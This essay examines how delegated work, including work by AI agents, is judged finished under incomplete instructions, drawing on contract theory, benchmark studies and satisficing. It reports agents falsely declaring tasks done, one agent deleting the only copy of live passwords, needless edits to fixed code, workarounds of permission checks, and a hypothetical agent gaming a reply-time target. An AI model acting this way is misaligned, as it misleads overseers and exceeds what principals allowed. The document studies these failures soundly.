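# Deciding when a delegated task is finished under incomplete specifications

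## What it means for delegated work to be finished

Delegated work is work that one party does for another, such as a contractor fitting a kitchen, an analyst writing a market study, or an AI agent (a language model that acts step by step through software tools, with little supervision) tidying a company's files. The principal wants the work done and bears the result, the delegate does the work, and the overseer judges it on the principal's behalf. The overseer may be the principal, an outside inspector, or another AI system. Eventually the delegate must stop, and the overseer must accept or refuse the result. These decisions are difficult because instructions seldom settle, for every possible result, whether it counts as done. Instructions that leave this question open for some results are an incomplete specification, and most open-ended work is done under such instructions.

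Suppose a company tells an AI agent to merge the duplicates among its 40,000 customer records. The company hasn't said what counts as a duplicate, how many leftover duplicates are tolerable, or which fields must not change. Two records share a surname and a street address but have different phone numbers. They may belong to one customer who changed numbers, or to a mother and her son. If the agent merges them, it must also choose which number to keep. Hours later, the agent reports that it has finished, and the company has to decide how much to rely on that report.

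### Stopping, accepting and settling

In everyday speech, "finished" covers three separate decisions. The delegate decides to stop, the overseer decides whether to accept the work, and the two sides decide whether anything missing or wrong calls for a repair, a discount or nothing. In the database example, the agent ends its run on Monday. On Tuesday, a data manager looks over the merged table and lets the sales team use it. Two months later, somebody notices that the agent merged several dozen pairs of records belonging to different people, and the company and the agent's supplier have to agree on who will separate them and who will pay for it.

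*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for markets of AI agents that separates delivering a task from closing it. A delivered result stays provisional until someone verifies it, and verification closes the task and releases the payment from escrow. By default, the work counts as successful unless the principal challenges it within a set period. The only penalty for an error found later may be damage to the delegate's reputation. The framework thus openly allows for a task to be closed while the work is still defective.

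Many AI agents run without that separation. A signal from the model ends the run, and if nobody checks the result afterwards, that signal also serves as acceptance. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated telecom task that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent declared the job done at a measured speed of 27.5, and the software ended the run. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) splits the two roles by letting the agent only propose to stop, while a separate program checks the evidence and grants or withholds permission.

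Accepting and settling are harder to separate, because what happens after a refusal changes the reasons for refusing. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) illustrates this with a small model. A researcher tries to produce an innovation worth V to a client. Nobody can describe the innovation in advance, but both sides will see its value once it exists. They can still write a contract without describing it. The researcher hands over a technique, and the client either accepts it and pays an agreed share of V or refuses it and pays nothing. Neither side may bargain further. The client gains by accepting a useful result, so the researcher earns the agreed price for useful work and nothing for useless work.

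Now suppose the client and researcher can bargain after a refusal, and that they would split the value equally. A client who promised 0.8V can refuse the result, pretend it is worthless, and buy it in a new deal for 0.5V. The researcher can foresee this and has less reason to work hard. In Tirole's model, no contract can then guarantee the researcher more than half of V. The client can lower the price by refusing, which is a reason to decide in advance who accepts the work and what happens if they don't.

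### Why the instructions stay incomplete

Tirole lists the three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts: the parties cannot foresee every case, writing down the cases they do foresee costs too much, and a court must be able to verify whatever the contract depends on. All three apply to the database. The company never thought of customers who keep two accounts on purpose, one private and one for business. Its 40,000 records form 799,980,000 possible pairs, so it can only write general rules, and someone would have to find the exceptions and write them down. If the company asks for a table "clean enough for the sales team", no outsider can verify whether it got one.

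Tirole's own lecture was a delegated task of this kind. When he agreed to give it, nobody had defined a proper lecture on the subject beyond a vague intent that it should suit a general audience and offer ideas for future research. But he cautions that a result nobody can describe may still be foreseeable. The client in his model cannot describe the innovation but knows what a useful one would be worth, so deciding whether to accept it afterwards can partly replace describing it beforehand.

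Judging finished work can replace specifying it in advance only if someone can recognize good work when they see it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), its background paper for that year's economics prize, gives the example of a researcher developing a new technology for a company. It may be impossible to specify the innovation beforehand and to verify its quality or effect on profit afterwards. In that case, the parties cannot base pay on results and can only agree on who gets to decide.

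Hart (2017), one of the two prizewinners, built his theory on that point. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine beside it. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and the contract cannot list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of it. Hart calls the right to decide what the contract leaves out the residual control right, and in his theory it belongs to whoever owns the asset. The word "duplicate", like "pure", leaves some cases undecided. The company owns the database, so it has the right to decide what the word means, but an agent that runs unattended exercises that right in the company's place every time it merges a doubtful pair.

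In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this economics to AI. They focus mainly on the reward function, the rule that sets how much each action in each situation is worth when an AI system is trained. They match the reasons for its gaps to the reasons for gaps in contracts. Designers fail to think of every case, and coding for the cases they do think of takes effort. Some things people value can't practically be expressed as a reward, much as courts can't verify some facts. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to revise the reward once they know more. They conclude that misspecified rewards are no accident and that designers should plan for them.

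They also point out that a single instruction often implies several tasks. "Get coffee" means getting coffee without hurting anyone in the break room. "Merge the duplicates" means combining records that belong together, keeping different people's records separate and leaving order histories intact. Some of these tasks are harder to measure than others. For example, wrongly merged records are harder to count than removed ones. Rewarding the measurable part draws effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test.

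Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can delegate with incomplete instructions because law and custom fill the gaps. A woman paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible doesn't solve this problem, because the boxes could hold medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case the vase wouldn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution must let AI systems draw on norms from outside the reward, as the woman draws on norms from outside her contract.

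The agents of 2026 take instructions in ordinary language and fill in many implied requirements without being asked, but they do so unevenly. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 48 computer tasks, over 20,160 runs.

| What the agents knew | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
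| No stated goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The test behind the last row was harsh on the agents, because the researchers held them to restrictions that nobody had mentioned, in environments they had stocked with forbidden tools. The contrast still matters to an overseer, because work is visibly unfinished when the agent wasn't told about a goal but looks complete when it wasn't told about a constraint. For example, an agent that nobody has told to leave billing addresses alone may well hand over a tidy table with the wrong addresses in it.

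Gaps like these are normal, at least in programming, where the best counts come from. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) classified 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks. Only about 5% of the requests stated the desired behavior or the motive, although stating the desired behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 percentage points.

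An agent could ask the user about missing requirements. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already stated.

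### Four errors

A delegate can stop while something the principal required is still missing or wrong (a premature stop), as with the connection at 27.5 megabits. A delegate can also continue after the principal would have wanted the work to end, or do more than the principal asked (an overrun). The overseer can err by accepting defective work as done (false acceptance) or by refusing sound work (false rejection).

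Overrun is the least familiar of these, and it can happen even when the task is completed. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up a folder of five files, two of them trash. The coding agent Claude Code deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and the automatic check for success still passed because the trash was gone. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. So it usually inferred the boundary correctly, but not reliably enough to be trusted with a folder containing passwords.

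People can disagree about what counts as an overrun. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines overeagerness as surprising, sometimes reckless action that pursues the user's own goals but goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect. That standard is an implied term, and reasonable users who expect different things will judge the same action differently.

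The errors also differ in how reversible they are. An overseer who spots a premature stop can ask for another round of work, but an overrun may be beyond repair before anyone looks. Tomašev and colleagues class tasks by reversibility for this reason, noting that flagging a database entry is easy to undo while deleting a database is not. Similarly, a company can still disagree with an agent that only marks suspected duplicates, but not after the agent has merged them and discarded the originals.

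No overseer can eliminate all these errors by being strict. Suppose the overseer sums up the evidence in a score s and accepts the work when s reaches a threshold t. The false acceptance rate is the probability that s ≥ t when the work is defective, and the false rejection rate is the probability that s < t when it is sound. Raising t never increases the first rate or decreases the second. If t is high enough, the overseer accepts nothing, which prevents false acceptances but rejects all sound work. Stopping rules involve the same tradeoff. A rule that always continues never stops too early, but Liu remarks that it is not useful.

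Liu's experiment measured the tradeoff between stopping too early and blocking complete work from finishing. Agents worked on synthetic data questions, starting either from an incomplete state or from one that already held all the support they needed. Each stopping method had 66 runs of each kind. A permissive controller stopped too early in 40 of the incomplete runs and never blocked a complete one. A stricter method, a language model that read the whole record of the work, stopped too early in 18 incomplete runs but wrongly blocked 21 complete runs from finishing.

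Liu's own verifier avoided both errors, without trading one for the other, because it had better evidence. It had a trusted list, fixed beforehand, of every answer the task required, and it recomputed each answer from the records. It used about 4,650 more tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run than the controller did. In open-ended work, the parties don't have such a list.

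When the overseer can't get better evidence, the threshold for accepting the work should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the overseer's probability that the work is defective, A the harm from a false acceptance and R the harm from a false rejection. The expected harm is pA from accepting and (1 − p)R from rejecting, so accepting is better when p < R/(A + R). If fused customer records would do the company nine times as much harm as a needless second pass, it should accept only when p is below 10%. For a list of addresses for holiday cards, where the two mistakes might do about equal harm, the threshold would be about 50%.

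### Four families of rule

People have developed four main kinds of rule for ending work under incomplete instructions. One is to test the result against acceptance criteria, which are conditions agreed in advance, such as a maximum number of wrong merges in a sample. Another is satisficing, in which the delegate accepts the first result that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best. A third is to limit how hard a machine pursues its goal, for instance by using a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted range of plans. The fourth is to accept work that is substantially complete. Courts do this under the doctrine of substantial performance, which entitles a contractor whose work is complete in all that matters to the agreed price, less a deduction for defects.

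## Writing down what counts as finished before the work begins

Acceptance criteria are only useful if two people who disagree about the work can check them and get the same answer. "The customer table should be clean" is too vague for that, so a company might instead write "no two records share a name and an email address", which a short database query can settle and neither side can reinterpret after seeing the result. But the query covers less than the company meant by "clean", and a delegate may deliver only what the query tests.

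Software teams write acceptance criteria for each item of work, and many also keep a definition of done, which is a list of conditions that apply to every item. For a search box on a shop's website, one acceptance criterion might be that a misspelled brand name still finds the brand. The definition of done might be that a second programmer has read the code, all the automatic tests pass and the help pages are up to date. In Scrum, a popular method of organizing software work in short cycles, an item that falls short of the definition of done goes back on the list of outstanding work. The definition of done is a good place for requirements that everybody takes for granted without mentioning them. Huang and colleagues found that agents seldom kept to constraints they hadn't been told about, so a company that delegates often could write down its usual constraints once and attach them to every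 task.

### What to write down

The principal should first describe the required result as a state of the finished work. "Merge the duplicates" describes an activity, and an agent could merge many duplicates without anyone knowing how many were left. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), a proposed procedure for engineering with AI agents, recommends that a team fixing a bug record what the program does now and what it should do, then write a test that fails on the current program. A test that already passes can't show that the fix worked. The paper also recommends naming the edge cases and likely failures before starting. Few developers do all this, and most of those Kim and colleagues studied didn't state the desired behavior.

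The next thing to write down is what must stay the same. Listing protected things is safer than listing forbidden commands, because an agent can often get the same effect another way. *Agentic Agile-V* cites a stress test of the permission checks in Claude Code's auto mode. Those checks may fail when the agent can edit a file to get the same effect as a command. A ban on the delete command may therefore not protect a customer's orders, but a requirement that the number of orders and their total value stay the same will expose a missing order however the agent lost it.

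The principal should also limit the time and money available for the task. A delegate that reaches the limit has a reason to stop but no evidence that the work is complete, and it should make that distinction clear in its report. If the delegate discovers halfway that it needs a larger budget, Tomašev and colleagues would have the principal reconsider the arrangement and perhaps switch to another delegate. AI safety researchers have tried to build similar limits into the goal itself, so that a machine gains nothing from further effort.

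The written terms should also cover evidence, because the delegate can't always produce it later, for instance once it has discarded the original records. Tomašev and colleagues propose pairing each performance requirement in a contract with a way to verify it, and settling before the work starts how often the delegate reports and who may inspect its data. They suggest having a trusted service confirm progress without sharing the logs when the logs contain private information. In the bug-fixing procedure, the delegate must also explain what its fix does not address, which gives the overseer a place to start checking.

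### Endings other than success

An agent with no acceptable way to report failure can only keep going or claim success. The principal should say which other endings are allowed. The task may be infeasible, for example because the company wants a postal code in every record and some customers live in countries without postal codes. The agent may be stuck because it lacks a password. There may be nothing to do because a colleague merged the duplicate records last week. Or two requirements may conflict, and the agent returns the task for a decision. The principal should give these endings separate names because each needs a different response, which may be changing the requirement, supplying the password, closing the request or making the decision.

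Coding agents often make unnecessary changes when nobody mentions that doing nothing is allowed. ETH SRI, a computer science lab at ETH Zurich, gave agents reports of bugs that programmers had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Across 235 tasks, no model did so significantly more than half the time. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 24% of cases. Its success rate rose to 77% when the researchers told it to check whether the bug still existed, try to reproduce it, and fix it only if the reproduction succeeded. When they told it only to reproduce the bug before patching, the rate was 30%.

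Several members of the lab then ran a more detailed study. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared four instructions on 200 already-fixed bugs.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
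| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini did better here than in the lab's first run, which included newer and more obscure code, but permission to change nothing had the largest effect in both. Detecting that the bug was gone wasn't the main obstacle, since Sonnet 4.6 did so in 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth, according to an AI judge whose labels matched a human's about four times in five. If those counts are roughly right, Sonnet 4.6 edited code it had identified as correct in at least one run in seven under the third instruction. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest moved its score from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. Providing a ready-made test for the fixed bug helped more, raising Sonnet 4.6 to 72.7% and GPT-5.4 mini to 70.0%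 with no change to the instructions.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a similar experiment with four models, each run 50 times. Every model edited correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. The researchers counted agents that deliberately submitted no changes separately from agents that ran out of steps without deciding. An overseer who sees only untouched code can't tell these apart, so the agent needs to report whether it chose to change nothing or ran out of steps.

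People disagree about the cause. Doug Seven, in *Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are*, argues that "fix this bug" presupposes a bug, and that the jump from 24% to 77% proves the models already had the ability. ETH SRI puts more blame on training, which rewarded models for producing patches but not for concluding that no patch was needed.

A further test by Gloaguen and colleagues suggests that wording can't be the whole explanation. They took 150 bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so the code still needed repair. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the agents were also given permission to change nothing, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. If the agents had lacked only permission, they would have left code unchanged only when it needed no repair.

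Whether to give the permission depends on how many of the tasks are already finished. For GPT-5.4 mini, it prevented 28 needless edits per 100 finished tasks and caused about 16 more wrong refusals per 100 half-finished ones. If both errors are equally bad, the permission helps when more than about 37% of these tasks are already finished. Many of the extra refusals may also have made no difference, because the agent repaired only 5.3% of the half-fixed bugs without the permission and 2.9% with it. On bugs that nobody had touched, the permission did no measurable harm.

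The draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft should guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so nobody knows how well models will follow it. That will depend largely on whether they recognize a workaround. For example, an agent without access to the billing system might find a data import that lets it write there anyway, and treat this as ordinary problem-solving.

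### Splitting the task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which a principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal splits the task, and keeps splitting the parts until each one can be verified with an available method, such as an automatic test or a formal proof.

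The database job might split into five parts: standardizing names and addresses, finding possible duplicate pairs, deciding which pairs belong to one customer, merging those pairs, and moving their orders to the merged records. A program can check the formatting, the merging and the order transfers. The search for duplicates is harder to check because missed pairs don't appear in the results, though the company could plant some known duplicates and count how many the agent finds.

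Records with the same customer number can be merged automatically, but splitting the task further won't show whether two records with the same surname and address belong to the same person. Somebody has to call and ask, or the company has to keep both records. Splitting is still useful because a person then has to judge only the doubtful pairs, not the whole table. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by assigning some parts to humans.

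Matters of taste are difficult for a different reason. Whether a logo is "compelling" depends on what the client likes, and the client may not know that until they see a few drafts. Tomašev and colleagues recommend human involvement and repeated feedback for such work, and trusted delegates or expensive oversight for open-ended research. This advice is sensible, but it means verification can't be a binding condition here, as it is elsewhere in their framework.

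The method also takes a lot of work. A careful principal drafts several ways of splitting the task and estimates the price, duration and chance of success for each, then has to negotiate, draw up contracts and run checks. For short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, this overhead can exceed the value of the work, so Tomašev and colleagues set a "complexity floor" below which the principal skips the procedure.

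Splitting a job into more parts also creates more chances to miss a defect. Suppose a job has 20 parts, and each accepted part has an independent 2% chance of a hidden defect. The chance of at least one defect is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Splitting reduces the risk only if the check on each part is accurate enough to offset the larger number of checks.

The company still needs a check on the finished table, because the result can be bad even if all 20 parts are sound. Suppose the company's standard address format drops apartment numbers. The formatting passes its check, the matching step correctly finds that two neighbors called J. Kim have identical details, and the merging step correctly merges them.

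### Asking, assuming and following custom

The delegate will meet cases that even careful instructions don't cover. It can then ask the principal, make an assumption and record it, or do what people in that line of work usually do.

A delegate should ask a question when wH > C, where w is the probability that its best guess is wrong, H is the harm a wrong guess would do, and C is the cost of asking, including time and delay. Suppose a wrong merge costs the company $20, the agent's guess about a doubtful pair is wrong 20% of the time, and a question costs $5 of a manager's time. The expected harm per pair is $4, so asking about a single pair isn't worth it. But if 600 pairs raise the same doubt, guessing would cost about $2,400, and one question about the rule might avoid most of that. A good delegate therefore collects similar cases and asks about the rule.

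Current agents are poor at judging when to ask for clarification. In *PersonaCUABench*, most models hardly ever asked, and many of the questions were needless. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be less likely to challenge a request because they have learned to please people and follow instructions. The problem can grow when one agent passes work to another, since each may carry out a slightly misunderstood request without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to query. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for agents that serve a professional's clients. When the professional and the client want incompatible things, the agent should seek clarification, negotiate or request a decision, and record what happens to the commitments it has already made. Neither group has tested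 its proposal.

Telling an agent to think harder about what the task means does not seem to be enough. *Confident and Wrong* tested a prompt, given before any editing, that was meant to prevent misreadings. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%, so the prompt made little or no difference to either.

Recording an assumption takes up less of the principal's time than asking a question, and it suits choices that are easy to undo. A useful entry gives the gap, the choice the delegate made, the number of records affected and the way to reverse it. A manager can quickly review ten such entries, but not 40,000 records. The delegate can only record the assumptions it notices, so if it has misread the request, its list won't include that misreading.

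Custom can cover things that neither side thought to mention. Most data clerks would back up thousands of records before changing them, even if nobody asked. Agents have picked up many such habits, but the oversteps that Qu and colleagues recorded were too frequent for anyone to rely on custom when a step is irreversible. In those cases, the agent should ask or leave things as they are.

Some gaps in a specification only become visible halfway through the work, after both sides have committed. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore include terms in the contract for renegotiation and for compensating the delegate if the principal cancels. Otherwise, the principal could add requirements without paying for them by claiming the delegate should have guessed them.

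### One page for the customer database

With all this in mind, the company might give its agent the following page.

| Heading | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Required result | No two records share both a name and an email address. Merge such pairs and no others. Where two merged records disagree, keep the newer entry. |
| Must not change | The number of orders, their total value, and all billing addresses. If a pair has two billing addresses, leave it alone and list it. |
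| Limits | Eight hours and $150. Work on a copy of the table made on Friday evening. |
| Evidence | A log of every merge with both original records; a list of doubtful pairs; counts of records and orders before and after; a list of assumptions. |
| Acceptance | The counts agree with the log, and a data manager finds no more than one wrong merge among 200 chosen at random. |
| Permitted endings | Finished; nothing to merge; infeasible; stuck; decision needed. Give the reason and hand over the log in every case. |
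| Cases not covered | Ask once about each kind of case that affects more than 50 records. Otherwise leave the records alone and list them. |

This page is much better than "merge the duplicates" because the agent no longer has to invent a definition of a duplicate, and the company can undo mistakes. Whoever designs the acceptance test still has to work out how much a sample of 200 proves. The page also has other gaps, two of which could do real damage.

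Suppose a customer told a company in 2023 to stop sending her advertising. In 2025 she bought something without logging in, and the company's software created a second record with advertising switched on by default. The two records share a name and an email address, so the agent merges them and keeps the newer entry. Her refusal is now only in the log. The data manager sees that both records belong to the same woman and marks the merge as correct. The agent had no reason to ask, because the rule about newer entries seemed to cover the case. Someone who knew the trade's customs, or the privacy laws of many countries, would have kept the refusal.

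The other gap comes from working on a copy as a precaution. Over the weekend, the sales team adds 90 customers to the live table and corrects 40 phone numbers. On Monday, the manager accepts the agent's work and replaces the live table with the merged copy, which erases the sales team's weekend changes. The counts still match the log because both are based on Friday's table. The company could instead apply the logged merges to the live table, but then someone would have to decide how to handle records that the sales team changed after the agent read them.

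## Choosing a level that is good enough

The company with the customer database agreed to accept one wrong merge in a sample of 200, though it could just as well have chosen none or five. Most delegated work needs a similar level that counts as good enough, especially when the delegate could always keep looking for something better. Suppose the same company asks an AI agent to book a hotel for a two-day staff meeting but doesn't say how good the hotel has to be. Hundreds of hotels are within reach, and every inquiry takes time. To be sure of finding the best one, the agent would have to inquire at all of them.

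The usual alternative to looking for the best option is satisficing, where an agent making a booking would take the first option that was good enough. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956.

### Simon's rule

Economists had long assumed that a rational person knows all the options, can work out where each would lead, and can rank all the results on one scale. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replied that there was no evidence that people do these calculations in choices of any complexity. His model starts from an aspiration level, a psychologists' term for the result a person is aiming at. For example, a homeowner may regard $15,000 as an acceptable price for the house. Any offer of at least that much is satisfactory, and the homeowner accepts the first one.

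One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon answers that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never have to choose between the two. He adds that sorting offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation if extra money matters less and less above a certain point. His first answer works only when offers expire. An agent comparing hotels can often go back to an earlier one, and may well have two satisfactory offers at once.

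Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save an enormous amount of work. Simon tried this on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he searched only for a clearly won position.

Most choices involve several criteria, and people often can't say how much of one they would trade for another. Under Simon's rule, a person sets a level for each criterion and accepts an option only if it meets all of them. The company could ask for 60 rooms at no more than $180 a night, step-free access, and a station within 20 minutes. It wouldn't have to decide how much more it would pay to shorten the trip to the station by a minute.

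The levels can also change during the search. In Simon's account, they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce, so a search that starts too ambitiously can still end. A more persistent searcher keeps the level and looks for more options. Simon saw this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute. Many refused to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options. In his 1956 paper, Simon added that simple rules can be enough for an organism whose environment suits those rules.

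People searching on their own behalf can lower the level they will accept whenever they like, but a delegate who lowers it changes what the principal asked for. If a company wants 60 rooms near a station and no hotel there has that many, its agent could settle for 50, look 40 minutes away, or report that nothing fits. The company should say in advance which levels are firm and which the agent may relax, and by how much.

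### The best level when the odds are known

A delegate can calculate the best level if it knows how likely each result is and what resources each try uses. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, does this for a seller who pays a fixed cost c to see each offer and knows how likely offers of each size are. The seller should accept the first offer that reaches a level r, which economists call the reservation value. At r, the cost of seeing one more offer equals the expected gain above r.

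Suppose each option's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each try costs 0.02 on the same scale. If an agent has an option of quality r and the next one has quality x, the agent gains x − r when x is higher and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is therefore

∫ᵣ¹ (x − r) dx = (1 − r)²/2.

Setting this equal to 0.02 gives (1 − r)² = 0.04, so r = 0.8. One option in five reaches that level, so the search takes five tries on average and costs 0.10. Accepted options average 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. This equals r because an agent offered exactly r should be indifferent between taking it and starting again.

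Being able to return to earlier options doesn't help here, because r stays the same throughout the search and the agent would already have taken any option that reached it. But a deadline matters when offers expire. Simon's appendix shows, by working backward from the last day, that each day's acceptance price should equal the price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell on the third. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the seller should accept $15,000 or more on the second day. Following that rule from the second day on brings in $16,250 on average, so the seller should accept $16,250 or more on the first day.

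Back in the example without a deadline, it is easy to work out what happens when the agent uses the wrong level.

| Level | Average quality accepted | Average number of tries | Quality minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first option) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 50 | −0.01 |

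A roughly chosen level works nearly as well as the best one, since any level between 0.6 and 0.9 yields at least 94% of the best possible result. But setting the level far too high is much worse than setting it far too low, and an agent that insists on 0.98 does worse than one that accepts the first option it sees.

Delegates often don't know how likely another try is to find something better, or what drawbacks it would have. Simon noted that the seller needs virtually complete information about the offers likely to come in every later period. The hotel agent may know nothing about hotels in this town. The company also hasn't said how to weigh a quiet room against a shorter trip, so the agent has no single scale of quality on which to estimate the odds. One drawback of another try is the inconvenience to employees who are waiting to book their trains, which the agent can't see.

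An error about the cost is usually tolerable. If each try really costs 0.08, the best level falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the average search shortens from 5 tries to 2.5. Errors about the odds can be much worse. If no option is better than 0.7, the best level is about 0.53, and an agent that sticks to 0.8 will never stop.

Simon suggested that a seller without this information might start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer is acceptable. The seller would also pick a price low enough to be sure of a sale by some final date. An agent that started at 0.8 and lowered its level by 0.05 after every five failures might need many tries, but it would stop within 30 about nine times in ten, even if no option was better than 0.7.

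### Is satisficing just optimizing with search costs?

In an influential 1961 paper, the economist George Stigler treated shopping for a used car as an ordinary maximization problem. The buyer keeps looking until the cost of further search equals its expected return. On this view, a satisficer is an optimizer who counts the cost of searching, and the aspiration level is the same as the reservation value.

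Simon had shown the same equivalence himself with the house sale, and in his Nobel lecture (1978) he conceded that adjustable aspiration levels might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimizing. But he objected that Stigler's buyer has to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that is already too complicated to calculate. Making those estimates also takes effort, so to optimize fully, the buyer would have to decide how long to spend on them, which requires another estimate.

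Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) treat rationality as a fit between the structures of the mind and those of the environment, rather than comparing people with an ideal calculator. They study satisficing rules for sequential search as an example. If rationality is judged by fit, a level of 0.8 is sensible where one option in five reaches it and foolish where none do, however the searcher chose it.

Stigler's approach gives the better account of what makes a level good. A principal who knows the odds and the costs has no reason to ignore them, and the table shows how much the principal can lose by choosing a bad level. Satisficing and optimizing are still different procedures, because a delegate can satisfice without knowing the odds. It can also satisfice when the criteria have no common scale, and so no total to maximize.

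Optimizing also doesn't always get closer to what the principal wants. Simon pointed out in the lecture that managers can look for the best solution to a simplified problem or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. He and three colleagues had taken the first approach when they made a difficult factory-planning problem solvable by assuming that all the costs were quadratic. Their plan was optimal under that assumption, but at best satisfactory for a real factory.

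Satisficing is easier for an overseer to check. A manager can find out in a minute whether a hotel charges less than $180 a night. Judging whether the agent was right to stop after nine hotels is harder, because the manager would need to know what the tenth was likely to offer and how much time and effort asking would have taken.

### When a better option costs nothing

The effort of searching can't justify every case of settling for less. Suppose the agent has finished searching and has offers from two satisfactory hotels at the same price, one of which is better in every other respect. Under Simon's rule, the agent could still book the worse one if it saw that one first.

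The philosopher Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that it can be reasonable to choose less than the best even in such a case. In one of his examples, an office worker who isn't hungry turns down a free snack. The worker would enjoy it but feels fine without it. Slote also argued that an act can be morally right because it does enough good, even if the person could have done more. Critics reply that people who think one option is better, and see nothing against it, have no reason to choose the other.

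The snack example also doesn't carry over well to delegated work. The office worker gives up only their own enjoyment, but the agent would be giving up a benefit to the company. A manager might be happy to stay in a plain hotel and still be annoyed with an assistant who turned down a better one at the same price.

*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes two senses of "good enough". An outcome may be above an absolute threshold, or it may be reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Suppose one company requires a score of 80 and another requires a score within 10% of the best available. If the best option scores 60, the first company rejects everything and the second accepts 54. If the best option scores 200, the first accepts 80 and the second requires at least 180. An overseer can check the absolute threshold by looking at the result alone, but to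 check the comparative one, somebody has to find out what the best option was, which is work that satisficing was supposed to avoid.

In 2006, the philosopher Ben Bradley raised a more serious objection to satisficing as a theory of right action. If an act only has to reach a baseline, someone is allowed to deliberately prevent a better result, as long as the actual result is still good enough. For example, a company tells an agent to get the average reply time for customer complaints under four hours. New staff start on Monday and would bring the average down to one hour. The agent assigns them to other work and reorganizes the queue so that replies take three and a half hours on average. The agent has met the target, but customers wait longer than if it had done nothing.

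One way to answer Bradley is to allow people to settle for less only for the sake of something else, such as saving time or avoiding a risk. This rules out the agent's behavior, because the company gained nothing from the slower replies. But it also makes satisficing much less distinctive, since an optimizer who counted the time and the risk could make the same choice. Much of the disagreement may arise because the usual examples in favor of satisficing involve people with some reason to settle for less, while the usual objections are to settling for less without one.

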